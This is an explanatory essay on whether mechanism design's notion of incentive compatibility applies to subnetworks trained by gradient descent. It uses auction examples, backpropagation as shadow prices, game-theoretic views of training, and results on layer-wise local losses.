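# Does incentive compatibility apply to subnetworks trained by gradient descent?

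## What incentive compatibility means and how gradient descent shapes a component

A set of rules is incentive compatible when the people who take part do best for themselves by behaving as the designer intended. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972, and economists now apply it to auctions, voting procedures, regulation and contracts.

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, usually arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which a procedure called gradient descent adjusts a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on example data. The parts of a network depend on one another's results, much as traders or employees do, and some researchers describe them with terms from economics, including "incentive compatibility". But the parts don't state preferences, so it is unclear whether the term still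 means anything when applied to them.

In a network that classifies photographs, the early layers receive the picture, and the later layers receive only what the early ones pass on. The designer wants the early layers to pass on whatever the later ones can use. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when training gives the early layers a narrower target. They used ResNet-32, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training, which measures the error at the last layer and adjusts every layer to reduce it, gave a test error of 7.37%. They then split the network into successive modules, attached a small classifier to the end of each, and trained each module only on its own classifier's errors. The test error rose to 10.30% with two modules, 16.07% with four, 21.19% with eight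 and 24.59% with sixteen.

The early modules did their own task very well. A simple classifier working from the first module's output did much better than one working from the same depth of the ordinary network. But the early modules had discarded detail that was useless for an immediate guess and useful to the later modules, which couldn't recover it. Wang and colleagues call this kind of training "short sighted". They proposed a new training target that also favours keeping information about the original picture, and it restored accuracy to roughly the ordinary level with less than 40% of the memory. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) proposes another such target and reports better results than earlier layer-by-layer methods.

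Economists will recognize this problem from firms. A firm pays a department based on its own quarterly figures, the department drops work that the next department needed, and head office rewrites the bonus scheme. How closely this resembles training a subnetwork depends on exactly what economists mean by incentive compatibility.

### Mechanisms and honest reports

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), traces the modern theory to Hurwicz's definition of a mechanism as a communication system. The participants might be farmers considering a shared irrigation channel. Each has private information, such as how much the channel is worth to them, and sends a message that may be true or false. An outcome rule uses all the messages to determine whether the channel goes ahead and how much each farmer owes. Each participant also has a payoff, the quantity the analyst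 models them as maximising. If a farmer's fee rises with the value they state, they have a reason to understate it.

Incentive-compatible mechanisms remove that sort of reason. Their participants "would not find it advantageous to violate the rules" (Ledyard, 1989, *Incentive Compatibility*). Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, separates two kinds of violation, lying about what others cannot see and slacking off where others cannot watch. He calls a plan incentive compatible when honesty and obedience form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from them while everyone else complies. Both kinds of violation could matter for a network, since a layer's output is both its message to the later layers and the work it does.

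The clearest example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to one bidder. The table shows that bidder's gain (value minus price, or zero for a losing bid) for three possible bids, depending on the highest rival bid.

| Bid | Best rival bid $60 | Best rival bid $80 | Best rival bid $120 |
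|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | +$40 | $0 | $0 |
| $100 (the true value) | +$40 | +$20 | $0 |
| $130 | +$40 | +$20 | −$20 |

Honest bidding does at least as well as either false bid in every column of the table. Bidding $70 forfeits a $20 gain when the best rival bid is $80, and bidding $130 brings a $20 loss when the best rival bid is $120. In the other columns, the false bids give the same result as the honest one. This works because a bid determines only whether the bidder wins, while the best rival bid sets the price. Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, prove the general case in the same two steps. If the painting is worth less to the bidder than the best rival bid, only overbidding can change the result, and it brings a loss. If the painting is worth more, only underbidding can change the result, and it forfeits a gain.

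The property disappears if the winner pays their own bid, as in a first-price auction. A bidder who values the item at $100 and bids that amount gains nothing by winning. If the highest rival bid were $80, bidding $81 would gain $19. But the bidder doesn't know the rival bids. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the best bid trades a lower price against a lower chance of winning, and depends on how the others bid.

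Economists call a strategy dominant when it is best whatever the others do. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible when honest reporting is dominant for every participant:

payoff(truth, others' messages) ≥ payoff(lie, others' messages)

for every possible lie and every possible set of messages from the others. That is the strong grade, and the second-price auction meets it. The weaker, Bayesian grade asks only that honesty be best on average, given what a participant believes about the others' private information and assuming that the others are honest.

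An example of Myerson's shows the difference. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between the two. If a seller whose true value is $0 reports it honestly, they get $10 or $50, an average of $30. If they claim $80 instead, they lose the sale to the $20 buyer but get $90 from the $100 buyer, an average of $45. Lying earns this seller more on average, so the plan is not incentive compatible at either grade.

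Myerson repairs the plan by making the lie less profitable. If the seller claims $80 and the buyer reports $100, the sale now goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price of $80. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer claims $20, it goes ahead with the same probability at $20. For the $0 seller, honesty and lying now both average $33.33, just enough to make honesty an equilibrium. However, one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both traders doesn't happen. The repaired plan also meets the Bayesian grade but not the strong one, because honesty matches lying only on average. If the $0 seller learned in advance that the buyer had reported $100, honesty would bring $50 and lying about $67.

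Economists often add a participation constraint, which says that nobody should end up worse off by taking part than by staying away. In the repaired plan, this constraint limits one of the prices to $20, because a buyer with a value of $20 would refuse to pay more. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can satisfy this constraint, make honesty a dominant strategy and also guarantee that all possible gains are realized. The constraint also assumes that participants have an alternative to taking part. A layer can't leave the network and has no outside payoff to compare, so this part of the theory probably has no counterpart inside a network.

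Incentive compatibility guarantees less than its name suggests. The Academy's 2007 survey points out that honesty can be one of several equilibria, and some of the others may be much worse for everybody.

### How gradient descent changes a part

Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. For each parameter there is a rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly and all the others stayed put. The full list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

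new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is a parameter, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number the engineer picks. The procedure then takes another batch and repeats the step, usually many times.

Backpropagation finds all the rates in one sweep, starting from the loss at the final layer and working backward layer by layer. In a toy network with two parameters, the first layer multiplies its input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. With an input of 1, a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 2. If the right answer is 4 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4, and it falls at a rate of 4 per unit of extra output. An extra unit of a would add 2 units of output, because the second layer doubles its input, so the rate for a is −8. An extra unit of b would add 1 unit, so the rate for b is −4. With a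 learning rate of 0.05, the update raises a to 1.4 and b to 2.2. The new output is 3.08, and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.85.

The rate for the early parameter contains the value of the later one. If b were −2, raising a would push the output the wrong way, and the same formula would lower a. So under ordinary training, the update to an early layer reflects what the later layers do with its output. Wang and colleagues removed this dependence between modules by blocking the backward flow of gradients at the edge of each module, using an instruction called a stop-gradient. They also gave each module a local loss in place of the shared loss for the whole network.

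Training through later layers can produce a clear division of labour. A well-studied case comes from transformers, the networks behind current language models, which contain attention heads that copy information from one position in a text to another. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, two heads in different layers can together predict B. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an early head marks B as the item that follows A, and a later head finds the mark and copies B forward. Researchers call the later head, or sometimes the whole arrangement, an induction head.

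*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports this arrangement in a simplified transformer with two layers and one head in each. The loss covered only the network's answer for the final item, so the marks that the first head leaves at earlier positions could affect the loss only through the second head. The marks appeared even though no separate term in the loss favoured them.

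### What counts as a component

A component, or subnetwork, is any part of a network that an analyst picks out for study. It may be a neuron (a single unit), an attention head, a whole layer or a circuit, which is a set of units that together carry out a task. The analyst has to pick it out because the network's design specifies layers and heads but doesn't identify the working parts. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, not what they learn.

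Neurons, attention heads and layers are poor guides to a network's working parts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the observation that a network's parameters are one long vector with no obvious division into parts. They developed a method that splits the parameters into small pieces, of which the network needs only a few for any given input. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces they found in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Even methods with few built-in assumptions still assume something about which units to study, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial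 Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

Even careful testing can leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation, and several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour without error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the finding to real models. Several alternative groups of neurons could often produce the same uncertain answer, but this was less common for confident answers.

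This makes it harder to borrow from economics. An auction's bidders are known from the start, but in a network the analyst decides what counts as a participant, and two analysts can draw the lines differently while agreeing on everything the network does. The two heads in the induction example could be a sender and a receiver, or they could be one component, with no messages passing between participants. The boundaries of Wang and colleagues' modules are less arbitrary because each module is trained on its own loss. Moving those boundaries changed the test error by many percentage points.

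### What the definition takes for granted

The definition of incentive compatibility depends on several usually unstated assumptions that hold for a bidder in an auction. Each of these assumptions is open to doubt for a component.

- A payoff. The bidder's is value minus price. For a component the nearest candidates are the loss and the gradient, and it isn't obvious that a component receives either of them in the way a bidder receives a painting.
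- A possible conflict. The economist Theodore Groves noted in 1973 that the standard theory of teams has no incentive problem, because all the members share one goal. A network with one shared loss looks a lot like a team.
- Something to report. The bidder knows a value and can misstate it. A layer's output carries information, but calling it false requires some standard of truth. Forecasts have one, and proper scoring rules pay a forecaster most, on average, for an honest forecast.
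- An alternative course. The bidder could have written $70 on the slip. A layer with given parameters and a given input normally computes one output, so the alternatives have to lie in other parameter values.
- A horizon. Somebody has to settle how many of the later and indirect effects of an action count towards the payoff. For Wang and colleagues' modules, the count stopped at the module's edge. Economists have a weaker notion, local incentive compatibility, for participants who care only about their immediate rate of gain.
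- A preference. The bidder would rather have $20 than nothing. Gradient descent changes a layer's parameters in the same way whether or not there is anything the layer would rather have.

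## Whether a gradient is a payment

A price measures what one more unit of something is worth to whoever uses it. Backpropagation computes this kind of number for the output of every component in a network. The argument that training pays components starts from this similarity.

Suppose a two-unit chain like the earlier toy network instead has a weight of 0.5 in the hidden unit and 1 in the output unit. With an input of 1, the hidden output and the final output are both 0.5. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.125. Raising the hidden output by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.005, so the hidden output has a price of 0.5 per unit, measured in loss avoided.

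Gradient descent uses these prices to change the weights. Raising a weight lowers the loss at a rate equal to the price of the unit's output times the unit's input. That rate is 0.5 for the hidden unit and 0.25 for the output unit, so a step of size 0.1 raises their weights to 0.55 and 1.025. The final output rises to about 0.564 and the loss falls to about 0.095. The price of the hidden output also falls, to about 0.45, because less error remains.

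The price applies only to small changes in the hidden output. Increasing the hidden output by a whole unit would move the final output from 0.5 to 1.5, which is just as far from the target, so the loss would stay at 0.125.

### Shadow prices

The link with economics can be made precise by describing the network's calculation as a set of constraints: the hidden output must equal its weight times the input, and the final output must equal its weight times the hidden output. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives each constraint a number that measures how much the objective would change if that constraint were relaxed slightly. Economists call this number a shadow price. An extra hour on a factory's busiest machine has a shadow price even if nobody sells machine hours.

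In the chain, the multiplier for the final output is 0.5, the size of the error. The multiplier for the hidden output is that 0.5 times the output unit's weight of 1, or 0.5 again. (The signs depend on how one writes the constraints.) If a hidden unit feeds several others, its multiplier is the sum of one such product for each of them, so the multiplier, read as a price, covers every use of the unit's output.

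Yann LeCun derived backpropagation from Lagrange multipliers in 1988, and Recht's *Mates of Costate* (2016) gives a derivation for a single training example. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026) restates the result that, for fixed weights, the multipliers follow the same backward recursion as the terms in backpropagation. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes the forward pass as enforcing the constraints and the backward pass as computing the multipliers.

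*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recounts Oskar Lange's 1936 proposal that a planning board could find the right prices by raising them where shortages appeared and lowering them where surpluses built up. The board would need this trial and error because it wouldn't know every factory's methods. Backpropagation doesn't need it, because it uses every unit's formula to compute all the prices in one backward pass.

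John Wentworth's essay *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* compares competitive markets to backpropagation. At equilibrium, profit-maximising firms pass price information from the goods they sell to the goods they buy, much as backpropagation works from later layers to earlier ones. The essay adds that markets away from equilibrium use local information to move roughly downhill.

Once a network's weights and input are fixed, only one set of intermediate values satisfies the constraints. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that minimising the loss over those values therefore gives the same answer as maximising it. A factory's shadow prices help a manager choose among several feasible plans, but a network offers no such choice until something changes its weights.

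### A game with a player at every unit

*Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) recasts training as a simultaneous-move game. Every unit after the input has a player, called a protagonist, who chooses the weights on that unit's incoming connections. All the protagonists have the same utility, which equals minus the network's loss once the other players have made their best moves.

Those other players supply the derivatives. For each training example, an antagonist picks a straight line that never rises above the loss curve, and its score is the line's height at the network's output. Its best choice is the line that touches the curve at that point. Each unit also has a player called a "zanni", who does the same for the unit's activation function, which turns the unit's total input into its output.

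In the two-unit chain, the activation functions are straight lines, so only the antagonist has to choose a line. Its best choice is 0.375 − 0.5 × output. At an output of 0.5, this line equals the loss of 0.125, and its steepness is the price given earlier. The hidden unit's protagonist then has a utility of 0.5 × weight − 0.375. A higher weight would increase this utility, so the starting weights are not an equilibrium.

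In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own move. Schuurmans and Zinkevich's main theorem is that the weights, together with the best moves of the antagonist and the zannis, form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the weights are a KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker). If the weights can take any value, a KKT point is a critical point, where the gradient is zero. If the engineer has set limits on the weights, it can also be a point on the boundary where the gradient pushes straight against the limit. Ordinary backpropagation computes the best moves of the antagonist and the zannis, which determine each protagonist's payoff.

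Schuurmans and Zinkevich also used the game to train networks, replacing the usual training rules with regret matching, under which a player shifts toward options that would have done better in earlier rounds. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the resulting networks made fewer test errors than networks trained by standard methods. Many of their weights were exactly zero, including 63% of those in the final layer of one network. Gradient descent is therefore only one possible rule for responding to the same payoffs.

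The theorem requires a network without loops, a convex loss (straight or curving upward), and activation functions that are convex and differentiable. That excludes the popular ReLU function, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, because it has a corner at zero, but smooth functions can approximate it as closely as needed. Two older S-shaped functions aren't convex, but Schuurmans and Zinkevich handle them by splitting each unit into a pair of convex ones.

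The theory also restricts what can be a player. One player may control several units, which is how the theory covers image networks that reuse the same weights at many positions, but none of those units may feed into another. A whole layer can therefore be a player, but a circuit that runs through several layers cannot, and such circuits are often the components researchers most want to discuss. Attention heads fall outside the theorem as stated because they multiply activations by one another.

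More seriously, an equilibrium can be a very poor solution. Suppose both weights in the chain are 0, so the final output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. If either player changes a weight alone, the output stays at 0 because the other weight is still 0. Neither player can gain, so this is an equilibrium. Setting both weights to 1 would reduce the loss to 0, but both players would have to change their weights together. Schuurmans and Zinkevich acknowledge in a footnote that several players together can sometimes improve on an equilibrium. They prove that the equilibria of one-layer networks coincide with the best possible weights, but this guarantee does not extend to deeper networks.

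The equilibrium test may miss even a better move that a player could make alone. It checks a protagonist's possible changes while keeping the straight lines of the antagonist and the zannis fixed, and a straight line can't show that the loss falls again further away.

The theorem provides only part of what we want from incentive compatibility. Weights that minimise the loss are an equilibrium, so no player gains by departing from what the designer intended. But many weights that no designer would intend are also equilibria.

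### Gated games and the far-sighted seller

*Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) models each ReLU unit as a player that incurs a loss only in rounds when the unit is active. A unit is inactive when it outputs zero for a given input. Backpropagation then sends it no error signal, so its weights don't change, and the active units form a linear network. A player's regret is the gap between the loss it incurred and the loss from the best fixed choice in hindsight. Balduzzi proves that training converges to a critical point at a rate that depends on the players' regret.

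A unit that is never active has no regret. Balduzzi admits that this looks like a loophole for players to exploit, but replies that players don't control when they are active. Some ReLU units do become permanently inactive in practice.

Balduzzi also remarks that any neural network can be turned into a game by treating its units as players. This is true, but one could do the same with a thermostat and a boiler. Calling a particular network a game therefore conveys very little about it.

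Schuurmans and Zinkevich object to Balduzzi's version, partly because having a motive for an action differs from being restricted to it by the rules. But their own game is open to the same objection. Its players have motives because the game's definition assigns them utilities, and the computer runs the same calculation with or without that definition.

Balduzzi defines a player's loss in two ways. The first assigns every active player the loss of the whole network. The second multiplies the unit's error signal by its output, and the negative of this product is price times quantity. This second definition closely resembles a wage, but it would be a bad wage for a player who thinks ahead.

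If the output unit's weight stays at 1 while the hidden output varies, the price of the hidden output is 1 minus the hidden output.

| Hidden output | Price | Price × quantity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seller is paid nothing when the network is exactly right. A seller who understood this table would therefore hold the hidden output at 0.5, leaving the network no better than it started, just as a monopolist restricts supply to keep the price up. Gradient descent avoids this problem because each update treats the current price as fixed. Balduzzi's second definition also treats the price as fixed, as do the straight lines in Schuurmans and Zinkevich's game.

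If the payoff is the shared loss, the problem disappears, because the same far-sighted player would raise the hidden output to 1. The loss and the gradient looked like the nearest candidates for a component's payoff, and the loss is the better one. The gradient is the slope of that payoff, and a player who tried to maximise earnings at that slope could harm the network.

### Individual credit or one bonus for everybody

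Backpropagation computes a separate gradient for each unit's output, which serves as that output's price. A trainer could instead give every unit the same score for the whole network and let each unit adjust to it. Both methods address credit assignment, which Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines as turning feedback into improvements in a strategy made of interacting pieces. Demski suggests that mechanism design can often be seen as a credit assignment problem.

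Demski's main historical example, John Holland's classifier systems, used something much closer to money. Holland began work in the 1970s on these programs, which were made of many small rules that paid one another for services. Under a scheme called the bucket brigade, a rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it, and those rules did the same. The scheme attracted parasitic rules, which accumulated money by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves. Demski describes backpropagation as essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade attempted. Under backpropagation, a rule that triggered something that would have happened anyway would get no credit, because a small change in its output wouldn't change the result.

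Demski illustrates the reasoning behind a single score with a company that earns $100,000 in a quarter and can't tell whether its chief executive deserves any credit. It pays the executive a fraction of the total anyway. Some of these bonuses will reward bad decisions, but over many quarters the errors should cancel and leave the right incentive.

In *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues (2021) used rewards to train the units inside a network. Each unit drew its output at random from a normal distribution whose mean depended on the unit's weights. All the units then received the same reward, based on the error of the final prediction, and each unit's update made its latest output more or less likely in proportion to that reward. They prove that, on average, these local updates point in the direction of the true gradient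 for the whole network of random units.

Individual trials vary widely around the average. Suppose that, by chance, the hidden unit in the chain outputs 0.6, an improvement on 0.5, while the output unit lands 0.2 below its usual result for that input. The final output is 0.4 and the loss is 0.18, worse than the usual 0.125. A shared score penalizes both units, although the hidden unit moved in the right direction. Backpropagation would have credited the hidden unit correctly.

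Backpropagation beat every version of the shared reward that Gupta and colleagues first tried on small networks with one or two hidden layers, using MNIST and a standard house-price dataset. Adding baselines, which compare each reward with an expected one, didn't close the gap. The units learned, but the randomness of the other units made them settle on worse solutions. The shared-reward approach did better than backpropagation in a different setting, where successive examples closely resembled one another.

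Both schemes push the weights the same way on average, so they differ more in noise and the computation they need than in incentives. The price measures precisely how the shared score depends on one unit, whereas training with the broadcast score has to estimate that dependence by trial and error.

A commenter on Demski's essay proposed a third way of sharing credit, rerunning the system without each contributor and rewarding the contributor by how much worse the result is. Without the hidden unit, the chain outputs 0 and the loss rises from 0.125 to 0.5, so the hidden unit receives a credit of 0.375. The output unit also receives 0.375. But the two units together reduced the loss by only 0.375, so the total credit is twice the actual improvement. The Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing joint gains, averages each participant's contribution over every order in which they could have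 joined, and would credit each unit with 0.1875.

These sums also measure something different from a gradient. Another commenter observed that losing all one's blood would be fatal, but this doesn't mean that more blood would help. If the chain's weights were 0.5 and 2, its output would be exactly right and both gradients would be zero, although the network would fail without either unit. Demski himself cautions that any such division requires a model of what would have happened otherwise. In a network trained on labelled examples, the loss and the units' formulas provide that model.

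### What the word "payment" adds

When a winning bidder pays $80, the seller gains $80. Backpropagation makes no such transfer in the chain. It computes a gradient of magnitude 0.5 for both the hidden output and the final output, and the hidden unit's 0.5 isn't deducted from anything else.

The units also have no balance to draw on. The closest things to one are the weight, which went from 0.5 to 0.55, and the running average of past gradients that some training methods keep, but neither can be spent on something else. In Holland's systems, by contrast, a rule's money affected how much the rule could take part later.

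The amounts also don't add up to any fixed total. At the starting weights, price times quantity is 0.25 for each unit, or 0.5 in total, but the loss is only 0.125.

Mechanism design doesn't require money to change hands, participants to save it, or payments to balance. Suppose office workers each state their preferred temperature and the thermostat is set to the median. If everybody likes temperatures less the further they are from their own ideal, nobody can gain by misstating that ideal, even though no money is involved. An auction held only once can also be incentive compatible, so saving is unnecessary. Under Groves payment schemes, honesty is a dominant strategy, but the payments generally don't balance, so the organiser keeps a surplus or covers a shortfall.

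Mechanism design needs a payoff that depends on the participant's own behaviour and ranks the alternatives, along with some reason to expect behaviour to follow that ranking. The shared loss can serve as the payoff, because every value of the hidden unit's weight has a corresponding loss. Behaviour follows the ranking because the training procedure alters the unit that supposedly receives the payment, which no auction does to a bidder.

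It is therefore fair to call a gradient a price but misleading to call it a payment. In mechanism design, payments change what participants stand to gain. The second-price auction works because the bidder's payoff is value minus price. In a network, the gradient is not subtracted from any component's payoff, and backpropagation computes the slope of the loss without changing the loss. To give a component a different payoff, a designer has to write a different loss for it, as Wang and colleagues did when they gave each module its own classifier.

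## When components can have conflicting payoffs

As long as nobody writes a separate loss for any component, all the components of a network have the same payoff. One component then can't gain at the expense of the rest, which seems to make incentive compatibility trivial for ordinary networks. The argument has four steps:

1. A mechanism fails to be incentive compatible only if some participant can raise its own payoff by departing from the intended behaviour.
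2. In a network with one shared loss, every component's payoff is minus that loss.
3. The designer intends the weights that make the loss as low as possible.
4. At those weights, no change to any component can lower the loss further, so no component can raise its payoff by departing from them.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weak because it doesn't establish whether training will reach the intended weights. It also assumes that the designer wants the lowest possible loss. If the loss is a poor measure of what the designer wants, the components can share a payoff and still fail to produce it.

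### What is left when a team agrees

Economists had already drawn the same conclusion about people. When Groves remarked in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) that teams have no incentive problem, he was referring to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's theory of teams, in which several people act on different information in pursuit of one goal. A year earlier, in *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972), Groves and Radner had pictured each manager as a computer that an engineer programs to get the most out of the whole system. This picture simplifies firms but is close to a literal description of a network.

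A team whose members share a goal can still perform badly because they don't know enough. Groves and Radner studied managers who share a scarce resource and all try to maximize total output. They found that announcing one price and collecting one round of demands did as well as sending the resource manager the full details of every enterprise. As the number of enterprises grew, the percentage loss relative to full information shrank toward zero. These results depend on the assumption that production functions are quadratic. A narrow layer in a network creates the same kind of information problem, even when the components' payoffs agree.

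Coordination can also fail, as in the chain with both weights at 0, and a team can get stuck even at a solution that works fairly well. Suppose an early layer and a later one need to use the same internal code. The network gets 10% of pictures wrong if both use code X, 4% if both use code Y, and 50% if the codes don't match. Both matching pairs are equilibria, because changing one layer alone would raise the error to 50%. Gradient descent changes both layers at once, but in small steps that lower the loss, so it can get stuck at X if every path to Y passes through mismatched codes.

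Groves's main theorem has a similar limit. It assumes a best plan in which each person's part is the uniquely best response to everybody else's, and shows that nobody gains by leaving that plan, but not how people would arrive at it.

### A language model as an economy

Scarce resources don't create a conflict by themselves. Reddy, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Economics in Large Language Models*, describe attention heads and neurons as competing agents that must bid for limited computation, and they present their training method as mechanism design. The method adds a tax to the usual loss:

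total loss = task loss + λ × cost of computation

The penalty adds up the sizes of the attention scores and neuron activations, and λ sets how much it counts in the training loss. Gradient descent lowers this single loss by changing weights throughout the network. No head has its own payoff, submits a bid or is penalized separately for its own computation. The supposed competitors therefore share one objective, and the penalty changes that objective.

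The method saved computation when Reddy and colleagues applied it to BERT-base, an older language model with about 110 million parameters. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 84.5% without the tax and 83.9% with λ at 0.0001, while computation fell from 10.8 to 6.1 billion operations. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the score fell further, from 59.1 to 56.2. These results don't depend on whether the heads are called agents.

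Reddy and colleagues also argue that untaxed models behave like rational agents when resources are scarce. They allowed each token (a word or piece of a word) to attend only to the k tokens with the highest scores. When they reduced k from 512 to 32, the Gini coefficient of the attention weights, a standard measure of inequality, rose from 0.58 to 0.82. They interpret this as a strategic shift toward valuable tokens, but the rise is poor evidence of strategy because deleting the smallest weights and scaling up the rest makes any given set of weights more unequal. They also propose a softer constraint that subtracts the same number from every attention score, but this has no effect on the resulting weights.

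The paper refers to mechanism design but proves nothing about incentive compatibility. All the heads share one loss, so there was nothing to prove beyond the four steps above.

Incentive compatibility would become a real question if components had separate payoffs, and badly chosen payoffs could do harm. Suppose one head's computation lowers the task loss by 0.03 but incurs a penalty of 0.02, for a net gain of 0.01. If a designer split the 0.03 equally between two heads but assigned the whole penalty to the head that does the computation, that head's payoff would be 0.015 − 0.02 = −0.005. Training the head on this payoff would switch the computation off.

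### A conflict over three bits

A designer can create a conflict just by training a layer on the error of its own predictions, without adding any taxes or charges. Suppose a network receives three bits, A, B and C. A and B are independent fair coin flips, and the right answer is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. C matches the right answer 60% of the time, whatever A and B are. The first layer can pass on only two of the three bits. The designer trains it on the squared error of a local linear readout, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of those two bits plus a constant.

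Neither A nor B alone carries any information about the answer, and a weighted sum can't combine them usefully. The best readout from A and B therefore always outputs 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If the layer passes on C, the readout can output 0.6 when C is 1 and 0.4 when C is 0, which lowers the average squared error to 0.24.

| Bits passed on | Local loss | Final loss | Final accuracy |
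|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
| C and one other | 0.24 | 0.24 | 60% |

The figures in the final columns hold if the next layer can compute XOR and makes the best use of its inputs. Keeping C lowers the local loss by 0.01 but raises the final loss by 0.24. Under the shared loss, the first layer would have passed A and B to the next layer.

This conflict arises only when the local loss ranks the options wrongly and the first layer can't pass on all three bits. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, ranks the options in the same order as squared error, so it produces the same conflict. But if the designer simply counted right answers, a linear rule could get 75% from A and B by answering 1 unless both are 0, which beats the 60% available from C. A readout with its own hidden layer would also favour A and B, because it could compute XOR exactly.

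### What happened in real networks

Researchers have tried all these remedies. The new training target from Wang and colleagues cut the error of their sixteen-module image network to 12.75%, which removed about two-thirds of the added error. The target adds a decoder trained to rebuild the original image from the module's output, and it replaces the linear classifier with a more flexible local head. With eight modules, either change alone cut the error from about 21% to between 14% and 16%, and both together cut it to 11.13%.

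Language models show a similar pattern. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Moon, Zaheer and colleagues trained models of 125 million and 400 million parameters in two or four separate blocks. Each block before the last learned through a temporary head that predicted the next token. With ordinary training, the smaller model reached a loss of 2.771 nats per token (lower is better). With simple local heads, its loss was 0.046 higher with two blocks and 0.132 higher with four. More powerful heads, each containing a transformer layer, reduced the four-block gap to 0.078.

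In the four-block models, the first block alone predicted almost as well as the whole stack. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia", though they caution that the result doesn't directly show that the early blocks discarded anything. Making the first block also predict the token after next reduced the larger model's gap from 0.075 to 0.062, but adding the same task to every block except the last raised it to 0.086. They suggest that an early block has many later layers that can use the extra information, while a late block has too few.

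In another experiment, which failed completely, Moon and colleagues trained blocks to pick out their own future internal states from a set of decoys, hoping this would favour information about what comes next. The blocks could solve the task by encoding each token's position in the text, and their local loss fell to about 0.28, compared with 8.3 for guessing. But the full model's loss stalled at about 7.25, compared with about 2.9 when the blocks had next-token heads. The researchers then chose decoys that made position alone useless and restored next-token prediction alongside the matching task. The blocks combined position with clues about which document a token came from, and the final gap was still 0.154.

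Spare capacity helps, as the three-bit example suggests. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) trained image networks without labels, either end to end or one layer at a time, then tested how well a simple classifier could use the outputs. Making a four-layer network 32 times wider raised accuracy by 14.76 percentage points with layer-by-layer training and by 7.97 points with end-to-end training. At that width, layer-by-layer training was more accurate in all three runs.

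This happened partly because the end-to-end networks got worse late in training. In one run, accuracy peaked at 77.43% and ended at 75.39%. Yet on average the end-to-end networks finished with a lower training loss than the layer-by-layer networks, so in this case the lowest loss didn't provide the accurate classification the designer wanted.

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, varied the number of separate losses. They divided a twelve-layer image network into blocks and trained each block to score positive examples high and negative ones low. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.0% with twelve one-layer blocks, 67.6% with four blocks, 76.2% with two and 78.7% with one. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.7%. The layers of the single block had no conflicting losses, so the seven-point gap between it and ordinary backpropagation probably comes from using a different target from ordinary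 classification. The other 26 points were lost by splitting the network into twelve blocks.

Some of this shortfall comes from poor coordination. When all the layers train at once, each update to an early layer changes the inputs to the later ones, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Wu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error. In a toy version of the problem, the error leveled off above its minimum.

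*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved coordination between modules while keeping their losses separate. Each module in its language models predicts words using a read-only copy of the matrix that turns the last module's output into word scores. In a two-module model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 21.61 with ordinary training, 22.29 with the shared matrix and 22.73 with a private matrix for each module.

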